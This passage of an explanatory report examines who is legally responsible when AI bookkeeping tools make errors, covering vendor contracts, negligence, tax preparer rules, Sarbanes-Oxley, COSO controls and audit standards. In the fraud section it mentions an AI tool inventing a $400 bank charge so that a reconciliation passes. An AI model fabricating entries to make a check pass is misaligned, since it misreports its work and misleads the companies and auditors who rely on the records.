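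The company may not recover even $1,200, because it must first show that the vendor broke the contract, which is hard to do over inaccurate records if the contract doesn't promise accuracy. A written promise to separate principal from interest would help. Advertising is weaker evidence because, under Intuit's terms, the agreement replaces all earlier communications on the subject. Under Xero's terms, the exclusion for tax and accounting compliance could reduce the $1,200 to nothing.

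There is a reasonable case for some limits on vendors' liability. The vendor charges $100 a month and never saw the loan agreement, while the company could have compared its loan balance with the bank's statement in a few minutes. If vendors had to pay every customer's penalties, they would charge more, and careful customers would subsidize careless ones. Still, only the vendor can correct the tool for everybody. Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023), who worked at the tax AI company Blue J, suggested dividing responsibility along these lines. They expected tax professionals to remain responsible for advice but thought developers should be responsible for whether their tools work reliably. They also recommended that contracts specify the extent of any accuracy guarantee, and the QuickBooks and Xero terms offer none.

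### Can the company sue for negligence?

A customer who cannot win under the contract may claim that the vendor was negligent in building or testing the tool. The main obstacle is that negligence law often gives no compensation for pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or property damage. An office owner can sue the manufacturer of a faulty laptop battery that burns down the office, but often cannot recover a tax penalty caused by faulty software.

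Courts apply this rule mainly because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of people money, and because people who have a contract have already had a chance to divide the risk. California law governs the American terms of both Intuit and Xero, and the state's Supreme Court has relied on both reasons. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), it refused compensation to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove away their customers. In Sheen v. Wells Fargo (2022), it rejected a borrower's negligence claim against his bank over an application to modify his loan, because the claim arose from their contract. The first case would make it hard to sue the model developer, and the second would make it hard to sue the vendor.

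Accountants, as professionals, owe their clients a duty of care that covers financial loss. American courts have generally not extended that duty to software companies. In Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register, a business had bought a computer system in the 1970s to handle its accounts, and most of the promised functions never worked. The trial judge declined to recognize a new tort of "computer malpractice", and in 1980 the appeals court enforced the contract's exclusion of consequential losses. The buyer did recover the difference in value between the system it was promised and the one it got.

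A court has a better reason to reconsider a vendor's liability when the vendor does an accountant's whole job and advertises that it does. The customer would argue that it had, in effect, hired a bookkeeper. But the customer would also have agreed to terms such as Xero's, which state that Xero is not a professional services firm, so a court would have to decide whether that disclaimer outweighs what the product does.

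In California, a contract cannot protect a party from liability for its own fraud or willful injury. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025, in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products, that this rule applies to liability caps as well as complete exclusions. If a vendor learned that its tool was deducting loan principal for thousands of customers and deliberately hid the error, a liability cap in its contract would probably not protect it.

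### Negligent misrepresentation and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for purely financial loss if the person who received it reasonably relied on it. This claim, called negligent misrepresentation, suits AI better than ordinary negligence does because most of what AI produces is information.

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) is the best-known example. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

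British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called that a "remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It did not think Moffatt had to check one page against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The airline was the deployer, meaning the business that used AI to deal with its customers, and the case did not decide whether the chatbot's developer would have been liable. An accounting firm is in the same position if the chatbot on its website tells a client that loan principal is deductible. The firm cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the chatbot, and the developer's disclaimers do not bind a client who never agreed to them. The firm might owe the client $3,600 and recover almost nothing from its supplier.

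The decision is less useful against the vendor of a bookkeeping tool. It does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had not signed a contract requiring him to check the chatbot's answers. A business that accepted such terms would struggle to show reasonable reliance. English law is similar. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), the House of Lords accepted that someone could be liable for financial loss caused by a careless statement, but the bank that gave the careless reference won because it had disclaimed responsibility.

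A false statement can also be hard to identify. If the tool labels a payment "very likely" correct and it is wrong, that one mistake does not make the label false, since some entries that are very likely correct will still be wrong. If the customer could show that 30% of the entries with that label were wrong, the label would look like a misrepresentation, but the vendor holds the records needed to show this.

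### When courts refuse to enforce a cap

American courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses. In M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software (2000), a construction company used a program to prepare a bid and found that a bug had made the bid $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court enforced the license terms, which limited the company's remedy to the price of the software, and rejected the argument that they were unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Consumers have somewhat better chances, because some states restrict the exclusion of implied warranties in consumer sales.

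British courts have more power to intervene. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability in its standard terms may have to prove that the limit is reasonable. In St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd (1996), the council had used the company's program to administer a local tax, and an error in the program overstated the number of people who would pay it. The council therefore set the tax too low. The trial judge put its loss at about £1.3 million, but the contract capped damages at £100,000.

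The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a much stronger party with £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal then reduced the award because the council had recovered part of the shortfall from residents the next year. As with the $10,500 in the loan example, the claimant could not recover money it had not really lost.

A British company with a £100-a-month subscription would have a weaker case than the council, because it could have chosen another product, paid little, and could easily have checked the loan balance. A court might accept a liability cap of a year's fees. Excluding tax and accounting losses completely would be harder to defend, since preventing them is a major reason people buy accounting software. People who use an app for their personal taxes rather than for a business also have rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 that a contract cannot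 remove.

Australian law gives even small businesses a right to services provided with due care and skill. Suppliers of business services may limit the remedy, and Xero does. If Xero breaches a right it cannot exclude, it can choose to replace the service or pay the cost of replacing it, unless the law provides otherwise. The customer might get another month of bookkeeping software but no reimbursement for a penalty caused by the error.

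### Is a software maker a tax return preparer?

The section 6694 penalties could also apply to a vendor if it counts as a preparer. In 1985, the IRS took the position in Revenue Ruling 85-189 that a company selling tax return software could be a preparer if the program went beyond mechanical work and made substantive decisions about the tax. The current regulations keep this distinction. They exclude people who only type or copy, but they include anyone who gives the taxpayer enough information and advice to make completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter," even if that person never works on the return itself.

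A tool that classifies a payment as a deductible expense makes a substantive decision, so there is some basis for treating its vendor as a tax return preparer. But a preparer must be responsible for a substantial portion of the return, and the vendor in the loan example sold bookkeeping, not a tax return. For a preparer who does not sign the return, a deduction below $400,000 is not substantial if it is also less than 20% of the gross income on the return. The $50,000 deduction would therefore count only if the company's gross income were $250,000 or less.

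If the vendor did qualify and should have known about the deduction, the lower penalty on 5,000 returns would total at least $5 million. The money would go to the Treasury, not to the customers.

Responsibility is much clearer with human helpers than with software, which does not sign the tax returns it prepares. Intuit warns users of its expert assistance service that an expert who does enough of the work may have to sign the return under IRS rules, and then has primary responsibility for preparing it.

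### New rules in Europe and California

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the AI model inside an app. Contracts cannot exclude this liability.

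The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will rarely help with wrong books. Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property they use only for professional purposes or data they use even partly for professional purposes. Pure economic loss does not qualify. An Irish teacher who pays a €500 penalty because an AI app filled in a tax return wrongly has no claim under the directive, though national contract and negligence law still apply. If the app had destroyed the teacher's family photographs, the cost of restoring them could qualify. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but dropped it in 2025.

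Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law keeps other defenses, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It neither creates a new right to sue nor cancels liability caps.

In the loan example, the vendor could no longer argue that its agent posted the repayments on its own initiative. It could still rely on the $1,200 cap and point out that the company never looked at its loan balance. AB 316 also applies to the company, because it used the AI. If a lender relied on the wrong accounts and sued in California, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the bookkeeping agent acted on its own.

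## Who inside a company answers for its accounts?

If a company cannot blame its bookkeeping agent in court, it has to determine who among its own people is responsible. Accounting law requires the company and, in part, its directors and senior officers to keep accurate books, even when software posts the entries.

The strictest rules apply to companies listed on American stock exchanges. The company in the loan example is too small for them, so this section also uses a listed company a thousand times larger. It owes a bank $200 million and repays $50 million. Its AI tool records the repayments as expenses, so its books show a profit before tax of $70 million instead of the true $120 million.

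### The duty to keep accurate books

Congress added Section 13(b)(2) to the Securities Exchange Act in 1977 in response to companies that had hidden bribes in their accounts. It requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to keep books that reflect transactions "accurately and fairly" in reasonable detail, and to maintain internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. Those controls must give reasonable assurance that management authorized each transaction, that the records are good enough to prepare proper financial statements, and that someone regularly compares the recorded assets with the real ones.

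A company can break this law by accident. In SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments (1983), a federal court held that the SEC does not have to prove intent. The law also sets no minimum amount for a violation, although "reasonable detail" leaves room for trivial errors. The listed company has therefore probably broken the first duty, even if everyone there trusted the tool.

The clause about comparing records with reality mentions only assets. A company can follow it by reconciling its bank accounts every day and still miss the loan error, because a loan is a liability. The broader requirement to keep records that can support proper financial statements calls for comparing the company's records with the lender's statement.

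Individuals can break the law too. The Act makes it illegal to knowingly falsify the books or knowingly get around the controls, and the SEC's Rule 13b2-1 also covers people who cause someone else to make a false entry. Suppose a finance manager instructs the AI tool, through its settings, to record repairs as equipment. This raises reported profit because a company spreads the cost of equipment over several years. The manager caused the false entries, even though the AI tool recorded them.

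### What the chief executive and chief financial officer sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. WorldCom had deliberately misclassified billions of dollars of ordinary network costs as long-term assets.

Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also state that they are responsible for the internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses.

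The words "to their knowledge" protect an officer who did not know that the tool had miscoded the loan, but not one who certified an evaluation of the controls that never took place. The company must also disclose any change during the quarter that materially affected its controls. Handing the month-end close to an AI agent would probably qualify. So might a vendor's replacement of the model inside the product, though the company may not know about it.

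Section 404 requires management to report every year on whether the controls over financial reporting work. Management cannot call them effective if there is a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material misstatement, an error large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The error doesn't have to occur. If an AI tool codes $50 million of loan payments a year and nobody checks the loan balance, the company probably has a material weakness even in a year when the tool codes every payment correctly. (At larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on the controls.)

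Section 906 adds a criminal offence for officers who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements. An officer who honestly trusted a faulty tool does not commit this offence. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was willful.

### Bonuses paid on wrong figures

Since late 2023, the SEC's Rule 10D-1 has required listed companies to have a policy for recovering executives' bonuses after an accounting restatement, which is a correction of already published accounts. The company must recover any amount its current and former executive officers received beyond what they would have earned under the corrected figures, even if they were not at fault. The rule covers the three financial years before the company had to restate, and the company may not insure or reimburse the executives for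 the money they return.

The loan error would cost the executives nothing here, because it understates profit. Suppose instead that the tool records a new $50 million loan as sales, so the books show a profit of $170 million rather than $120 million. A chief financial officer whose bonus is 0.5% of profit receives $850,000 instead of $600,000, and must return the extra $250,000 even if the tool alone caused the mistake. Executives therefore have much more personal reason to look for AI errors that overstate profit than for those that understate it.

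An older rule, section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and only when misconduct led to the restatement, though the misconduct need not be theirs. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud. An AI error that involved no misconduct would not trigger section 304, but it could trigger Rule 10D-1.

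### Private companies and British directors

Most of these rules do not apply to a private American company, such as the one in the original loan example. Its officers still sign its tax return under penalty of perjury, and its directors owe duties under state law. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records. This protection would probably cover a director who trusted an AI-prepared ledger with no warning signs, but it would not cover one who had ignored repeated warnings.

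British law distinguishes less between large and small companies. Section 386 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to keep records that explain its transactions, show its financial position with reasonable accuracy at any time, and list its assets and liabilities. A British company with the loan error would list £200,000 of debt instead of £150,000. If a company's records are inadequate, every officer in default commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, unless the officer acted honestly and the failure was excusable. A prosecution over one miscoded loan seems very unlikely. An owner who let a tool run for three years without ever checking its books against other records would find it harder to show that the failure was excusable.

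The directors must also be satisfied that the annual accounts give a true and fair view before they approve them. Under section 174 they owe the company reasonable care, skill and diligence, and the company can sue them if they fall short.

In Re Barings (No 5) (1999), the High Court held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. The case followed the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after its trader Nick Leeson hid enormous losses in Singapore, where he ran both the trading and the office that recorded it. A court would very likely require directors to supervise work delegated to an AI agent in the same way.

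The Australian case ASIC v Healey (2011) is closer to the loan error because it also concerned a misdescribed debt. The directors of Centro, a shopping centre group, had relied on their finance staff and an outside auditor when they approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The Federal Court held that, since the directors knew about the loans, they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. On that reasoning, a director who knows that the company has been repaying its bank all year should ask why the balance has not moved.

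Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards of listed companies should declare whether their material controls were effective at the year end and describe any that were not. This applies to financial years that began on or after January 1, 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will make their first declarations in 2027. The Code is weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley because a board may depart from it if it explains why, and because each board decides which of its controls are material and could leave out those covering an AI bookkeeper.

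### Controlling an AI bookkeeper

The laws require controls but mostly leave companies to design them. Many American listed companies use a framework from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies that framework to generative AI. Its non-binding guidance recommends that each tool have a named owner with the authority to change it, and that staff treat the tool's output as a claim that needs evidence.

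The first control limits what the tool may do without a person. In one of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent posts an entry only if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no company policy. Everything else goes to a person. The threshold alone would let the loan error through, because the payment does match the bank line. A policy against posting payments to lenders automatically would stop it.

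Companies have long separated the person who records transactions from the person who approves them, which Barings failed to do. With AI, they also need to control who can change the tool's instructions, and COSO recommends that nobody who can change the settings also approve the results. It also suggests comparing the output of independent models, but the comparison is much less useful if both models use the same bank feed and neither has the loan agreement.

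A manager's approval can be a formality. COSO distinguishes between managers who look only at the AI's output before approving entries and those who check some or all of the entries against the documents again. In the first case, the company is relying on the AI as part of its control, and COSO expects it to record the instructions, settings and model version, justify its sampling, and show how it resolved exceptions. Many small businesses that post a batch with one click rely on the AI in this way but keep none of these records.

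Updates are harder to control. COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before a change takes effect, including a change by a vendor, but customers of online accounting software often cannot delay an update. They can instead suspend automatic posting and test the new version on old entries whose correct accounts are known. The test should include loan payments and other unusual items, because a small random sample would probably miss them.

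| Control | Does it catch the loan error? |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold for automatic posting | No, if the tool is confident that the payment is an expense |
| Ban on automatic posting of payments to lenders | Yes, if the tool recognizes the lender |
| Approval by someone who cannot change the settings | Only if that person recognizes the payment or opens the loan agreement |
| Test after a model update | Only if the test includes loan payments |
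| Comparison with the bank statement | No |
| Comparison with the lender's statement | Yes, because the lender shows $150 million and the ledger $200 million |

A company with one bookkeeper cannot separate every duty, but its owner can still make the last comparison in the table, which is the only one that works regardless of what the tool did.

### Whom people expect to blame

The law is much clearer about who is responsible than managers are. Bramwell's *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (2026) reports a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear whom to hold responsible as companies give AI more autonomy. In Wharton's annual AI survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies, published the same week, 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows but only 17% let them act autonomously, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common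 When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Gaetano's *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (2026), an Accounting Today roundup of studies, also found no agreement; the candidates included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

The answer depends partly on who is asked. The communications company 8x8 surveyed more than 2,500 technology executives in five countries, and CIO Dive reports that over half said their organization holds the chief information officer (CIO) responsible for AI errors, while 16% named customer service leaders and 6% legal leaders. Technology executives may well be more aware of the blame that falls on them than of the blame that falls on others. When the software company Asana asked 2,025 workers who should be accountable for an AI agent's failure, 20% chose the person using it and 18% the IT team, according to Startups Magazine.

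These surveys concern AI errors in general. In accounting, the CIO is a poor candidate because the chief executive and chief financial officer, not the CIO, sign the certifications under sections 302 and 906. But the CIO often chooses the software. Schellman, which sells AI assessments, found in *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) that the CIO or head of IT decides on AI purchases at 42% of the organizations it surveyed, and that only 36% of boards regularly discuss the risks of other companies' AI. A chief financial officer could therefore certify controls over a tool that somebody else picked and that the board has never discussed. *Decide before you deploy*, from CPABC, the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, recommends that finance and accounting generally own both the use of the AI and the resulting decisions, which fits the law better.

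Some managers blame the AI itself. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* describes a working paper that surveyed more than 1,200 managers, in which 23% of firms called their AI agents "employees". PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* quotes one of the researchers, Wiles, who expects the agent's owner to take the blame: "Every agent is owned by a person". That is good management advice, but the legal duty to keep accurate books remains with the company. An employee who supervises an agent and makes an honest mistake may still lose a bonus or a job.

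Giving AI a job title seems to affect how carefully people check its work. Managers who reviewed documents credited to an AI employee were 16% worse at spotting mistakes and 44% more likely to pass the work to someone else for review. Kropp, of the consulting firm BCG, told Fortune (2026) that people working with humanlike AI tools felt able to shift accountability to the technology. A second review is useful if the second person opens the documents. If the first manager didn't open them and the second assumes otherwise, the company has two approvals on file for the $50 million and nobody has looked at the loan agreement.

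## What is the auditor responsible for finding?

If neither manager opened the loan agreement, the outside auditor may be the last person who can catch the $50 million error before investors read the accounts. The auditor does not promise that the accounts are free of mistakes. Under *AS 1000*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion on them. The PCAOB writes the rules for audits of American listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. Auditors of private American companies follow similar standards from the AICPA, and British auditors follow a local version of the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs).

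### How large an error has to be

The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from a mistake or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. In American law, a misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Auditors turn this into a dollar threshold when they plan their work, often starting from 5% of profit before tax. The table applies that percentage to the two companies in the loan example and to a much bigger one that also makes a $50 million error.

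| | Small company | Listed company | Very large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax in the ledger | $70,000 | $70 million | $2 billion |
| Threshold at 5% | $3,500 | $3.5 million | $100 million |
| Loan error | $50,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Material by size alone? | Yes | Yes | No |

The threshold depends on the profit shown in the ledger, because the auditor does not yet know the true figure. The loan error understates profit, which lowers the threshold and makes the audit slightly stricter. If the tool had recorded a new loan as sales, the false profit would have raised the threshold and made the audit less strict.

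An error's size alone doesn't determine whether it is material. SEC staff guidance from 1999 accepts the 5% threshold only as a first step and warns that a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, raises an executive's pay or affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement. Even the very large company could have a material error if its lender limits total debt and the extra $50 million makes it appear to exceed that limit.

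Small errors also add up. If a tool records 400 repair bills of $5,000 each as equipment, no single bill matters to the listed company, but together they overstate its profit by almost $2 million. Auditors must keep a running total of the errors they find, except those that are "clearly trivial". According to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff are considering guidance on which errors count as clearly trivial.

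The small company probably has no auditor. American law doesn't generally require private companies to have an audit, though a lender may insist on one. Britain exempts most companies that stay within two of three limits: turnover of £15 million, assets of £7.5 million and 50 employees. An accountant who only compiles the accounts from the client's ledger gives no assurance about them. In a review, which costs less than an audit, the accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures. Comparing the loan balance with last year's would show that it had not changed.

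### Why a careful audit can still miss an error

Auditors describe the chance of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement as a product of two other chances:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss a misstatement. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sees a 50% chance that the ledger contains a material error. The tests may then miss such an error at most 10% of the time, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the auditor learns that an AI tool posts to the ledger without review and raises that chance from 50% to 100%, the tests may miss an error at most 5% of the time, and the auditor needs more evidence. Most auditors use words such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers, but the reasoning is the same.

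An auditor can do everything properly and still miss an error. The sample may not include the wrong entries, or someone may have forged a document. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, though they must respond to signs that something is false. Generative AI makes convincing fake bank statements much easier to produce, which is a good reason to get statements from the bank rather than the client.

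The loan error is different, because an audit should catch it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the auditor must test the figures in every significant account, however good the company's controls seem. For a bank loan, the usual test is to ask the lender to confirm the balance in writing. The reply would reveal the $50 million difference, and the auditor would have to resolve it. Auditors examine debts mainly to find missing ones, since companies usually want to look less indebted. This error makes the company look more indebted, but a confirmation would reveal either kind of error. An auditor who skipped it, and did nothing else to check the balance, would find it very hard to defend the audit.

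### When AI prepares the client's records

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires an auditor, before relying on a client's own reports, to test either their accuracy and completeness or the client's controls over them, and to check that the reports are detailed enough for the purpose.

Auditors have long been able to test a software rule just once, because the program applies it the same way every time. A rule that rejects every invoice without a matching purchase order is one example. In later years, the auditor may only need to confirm that nobody has changed the program and that the controls over access and changes still work. For this reason, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to be less risky than one that depends on a person.

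A single test isn't enough for a language model, which may treat two similar payments differently and which the vendor may replace mid-year. The auditor has good reason to test its work more like a person's, with samples from the whole year and a new sample after each update. Small samples are weak evidence. If a tool chooses the wrong account for 2% of entries, a sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes, and a sample of 60 has about a 30% chance.

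If the controls fail, or the auditor cannot test them, the auditor must assume they give no protection and do more tests of the figures themselves. That is easy for the loan, which needs one letter to the lender, but takes a lot of work for thousands of small expenses.

Two rules apply to a bank feed. The date, amount and payee come from the bank, and the company passes them to the auditor electronically. The auditor must therefore understand how the company received and processed this data, then test either the data for changes or the company's controls over it. The account code comes from the company's own tool, so it counts as company information, and the bank's involvement doesn't make it more reliable. The rule on outside data applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB, so auditors of most listed companies will first apply it to their 2026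 accounts.

Auditors were struggling to check data from clients and outside sources before AI bookkeeping became common. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reports that the PCAOB kept finding failings in how audit firms did this.

### Evidence that a system produces about itself

An AI tool can supply a lot of material that looks like audit evidence, including a confidence rating, a written reason for each entry and a label marking the line as reconciled. All of it is company information, and none of it is independent of the tool that made the entry. If the auditor asks the tool why it coded the lender's payments as expenses, the answer is no stronger evidence than an employee's, and the PCAOB does not let auditors support a conclusion with employees' answers alone.

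Under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so twelve monthly explanations from an AI tool are weaker evidence than one statement from the lender. The standard also ranks original documents above converted copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. When AI has extracted figures from scanned invoices, the auditor should look at some of the scans.

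The audit trail helps the auditor test whether the company followed its own procedures, such as having a person approve each entry, but it is not evidence that the account is right.

An audit firm also can't solve the problem by supplying the bookkeeping agent. SEC independence rules generally bar a firm from keeping the books of a company it audits, since it would be checking its own work.

### Reports on the software vendor

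The client's auditor usually cannot walk into the vendor's offices and test its systems. Instead, the vendor may hire another accountant to examine its controls and produce a SOC 1 report, which covers the controls at a service provider that affect its customers' accounts. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. (A SOC 2 report concerns matters such as security and privacy, and is a poor substitute.)

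ISA 402 sets out how auditors outside the United States should use reports on a vendor's controls, and the PCAOB's counterpart is AS 2601. Both address the relevant issues, though neither was written with AI bookkeepers in mind. Under ISA 402, an auditor who relies on a Type 2 report must consider the period it covers, whether the tests were adequate, and the controls that the vendor assumes its customers have.

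A good SOC 1 report could easily miss the loan error. Suppose the vendor's control is that the tool posts an entry automatically only when its confidence exceeds 95%, and the vendor's accountant tests this and finds that it works every time. The tool was 97% confident that the payments were expenses, so the entries were wrong even though the control worked. The report's assurance may also depend on customers reviewing the account codes, in which case it does not extend to the client's books if the client posts every batch with one click.

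A report can also leave out the vendor's own suppliers, such as the developer of the AI model. If the period it covers ends on September 30 and the client's year ends on December 31, it cannot cover a model that the vendor introduced in October. The auditor would have to find other evidence for the last three months or test the client's accounts directly.

### When the auditor uses AI

Auditors traditionally tested samples because nobody could read every entry. Software can now compare every invoice with every delivery record, which the PCAOB calls technology-assisted analysis. The board's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) reports that auditors use it mostly to identify risks, and increasingly to test the figures themselves. PCAOB inspectors had found that some auditors didn't properly evaluate the items their software picked out.

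The amendments took effect together with the rule on outside data. They govern any test of individual entries, including one an auditor performs with a language model, though they do not specifically address AI. An auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes, such as spotting risky suppliers and testing payments to them, must achieve both purposes.

American guidance on AI itself is still to come. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the PCAOB's new leaders had dropped almost every pending project except the one on technology. By November, the PCAOB planned staff guidance on the use of "super intelligence", the US government's name for AI, by companies and their auditors. For private companies, the AICPA's standards board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA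 Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

Britain is further ahead. On March 30, 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, published guidance on generative and agentic AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first on the subject from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards into system design, certification of tools, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms use professional judgment to decide how much of each they need. A firm could therefore test a tool heavily before release and review less of its output afterwards, which seems more realistic than the IRS's instruction to tax practitioners to review everything thoroughly.

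GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human* explains that, under the guidance, the firm and the "Responsible Individual", who signs the audit report, remain fully accountable when they use AI. In a 2025 review, the FRC found that the largest British firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality, so they may not know whether the tools help. Many smaller firms are waiting before they invest, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

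Audit documentation matters more when software does part of the audit. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did and found. The firm must complete the file within 14 days of releasing its report and keep it for seven years. The standard has no provision for work performed by an AI agent, so it is sensible for the firm to name the employee who ran the agent and save the instructions, model version, data and output. Saving the output matters most because a language model may not produce the same output again.

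### Fraud, and entries that only look like it

In an audit, fraud means a deliberate act by a person. When an AI tool invents a $400 bank charge to make a reconciliation pass, nobody intended to deceive, so the entry is an error. In the ledger it looks like a fraudulent entry, because neither has a document behind it. The auditor has to find out whether the entry is an error or fraud, since a deliberate false entry casts doubt on everything else that person told the audit team.

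AI bookkeeping also makes a standard fraud test less useful. Auditors search the ledger for entries with suspicious features, such as round amounts, unusual users or posting times outside office hours. If an agent posts 300 entries overnight, all 300 look suspicious because of their posting time. But if the auditor responds by excluding the agent's entries, someone could hide a false entry among them. This testing was already weak. The SEC's 2022 statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* lists insufficient testing of ledger entries among the failings that inspectors had found, along with auditors who responded to a fraud risk only by asking questions.

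The international fraud standard, ISA 240 (Revised), applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so most companies will first be audited under it for 2027. It gives auditors more detailed steps for when they suspect fraud. Audit reports that describe the most significant matters in the audit, as those for listed companies do, must also make clear which of those matters relate to fraud. The standard does not require auditors to use AI. The PCAOB is considering whether to align its own fraud standard with ISA 240, but its staff are still developing a project plan.

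### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose an auditor runs an AI tool over 10,000 transactions, of which 50 are wrong. The tool catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct entries.

| | Wrong entries | Correct entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 538 flags, about 7 in 100, mark real errors. The tool is fairly accurate, but correct entries outnumber errors by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on correct entries produces far more false flags than true ones. Investigating all the flags at 15 minutes each would take about 135 hours. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1% of correct entries, there would be about 100 false flags, and about 29 flags in 100 would mark real errors.

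About 1 in 946 unflagged entries is wrong, compared with 1 in 200 in the whole ledger. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the ten errors that remain. Ten $90 fuel receipts in the wrong account would total $900, but ten of the listed company's twelve loan payments, at about $4.2 million each, would total nearly $42 million, twelve times the threshold.

The second possibility is realistic because a tool's errors are not independent of each other. A tool that looks for unusual payments will probably miss all twelve of these regular ones. The auditor's model may also make the same mistake as the client's, especially if both use only the bank feed. The much older method of examining every payment above the $3.5 million threshold works better here, because all twelve payments exceed it.

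### Flags the auditor dismissed, and flags that never appeared

An auditor has to follow up on flagged items. Under PCAOB rules, when a test of individual entries identifies items for further investigation, the auditor should determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. A manager's assurance that flagged payments are fine is not enough without other evidence.

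This doesn't always require 538 separate investigations. Some audit firms asked the PCAOB whether they could test a sample of the flagged items, and it declined to set a fixed method. It did accept that an auditor may sometimes group items with a common cause. Its example is a set of differences between invoices and payments that all result from exchange rates and that the company has recorded correctly. An auditor could likewise group two flagged payments to First National, and the loan agreement would resolve both. The agreement would also lead the auditor to the ten payments without flags. Grouping hundreds of unrelated flags as "probably false alarms" would not be acceptable, even though most of them are false alarms.

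An auditor may also be tempted to adjust the tool until it produces fewer flags. The amendments contain no separate rule on this, though commenters asked about it. A change can be legitimate, such as when the tool mistakenly flagged every payment in euros. But the auditor should record the reason in the file, and must keep there any information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant matter.

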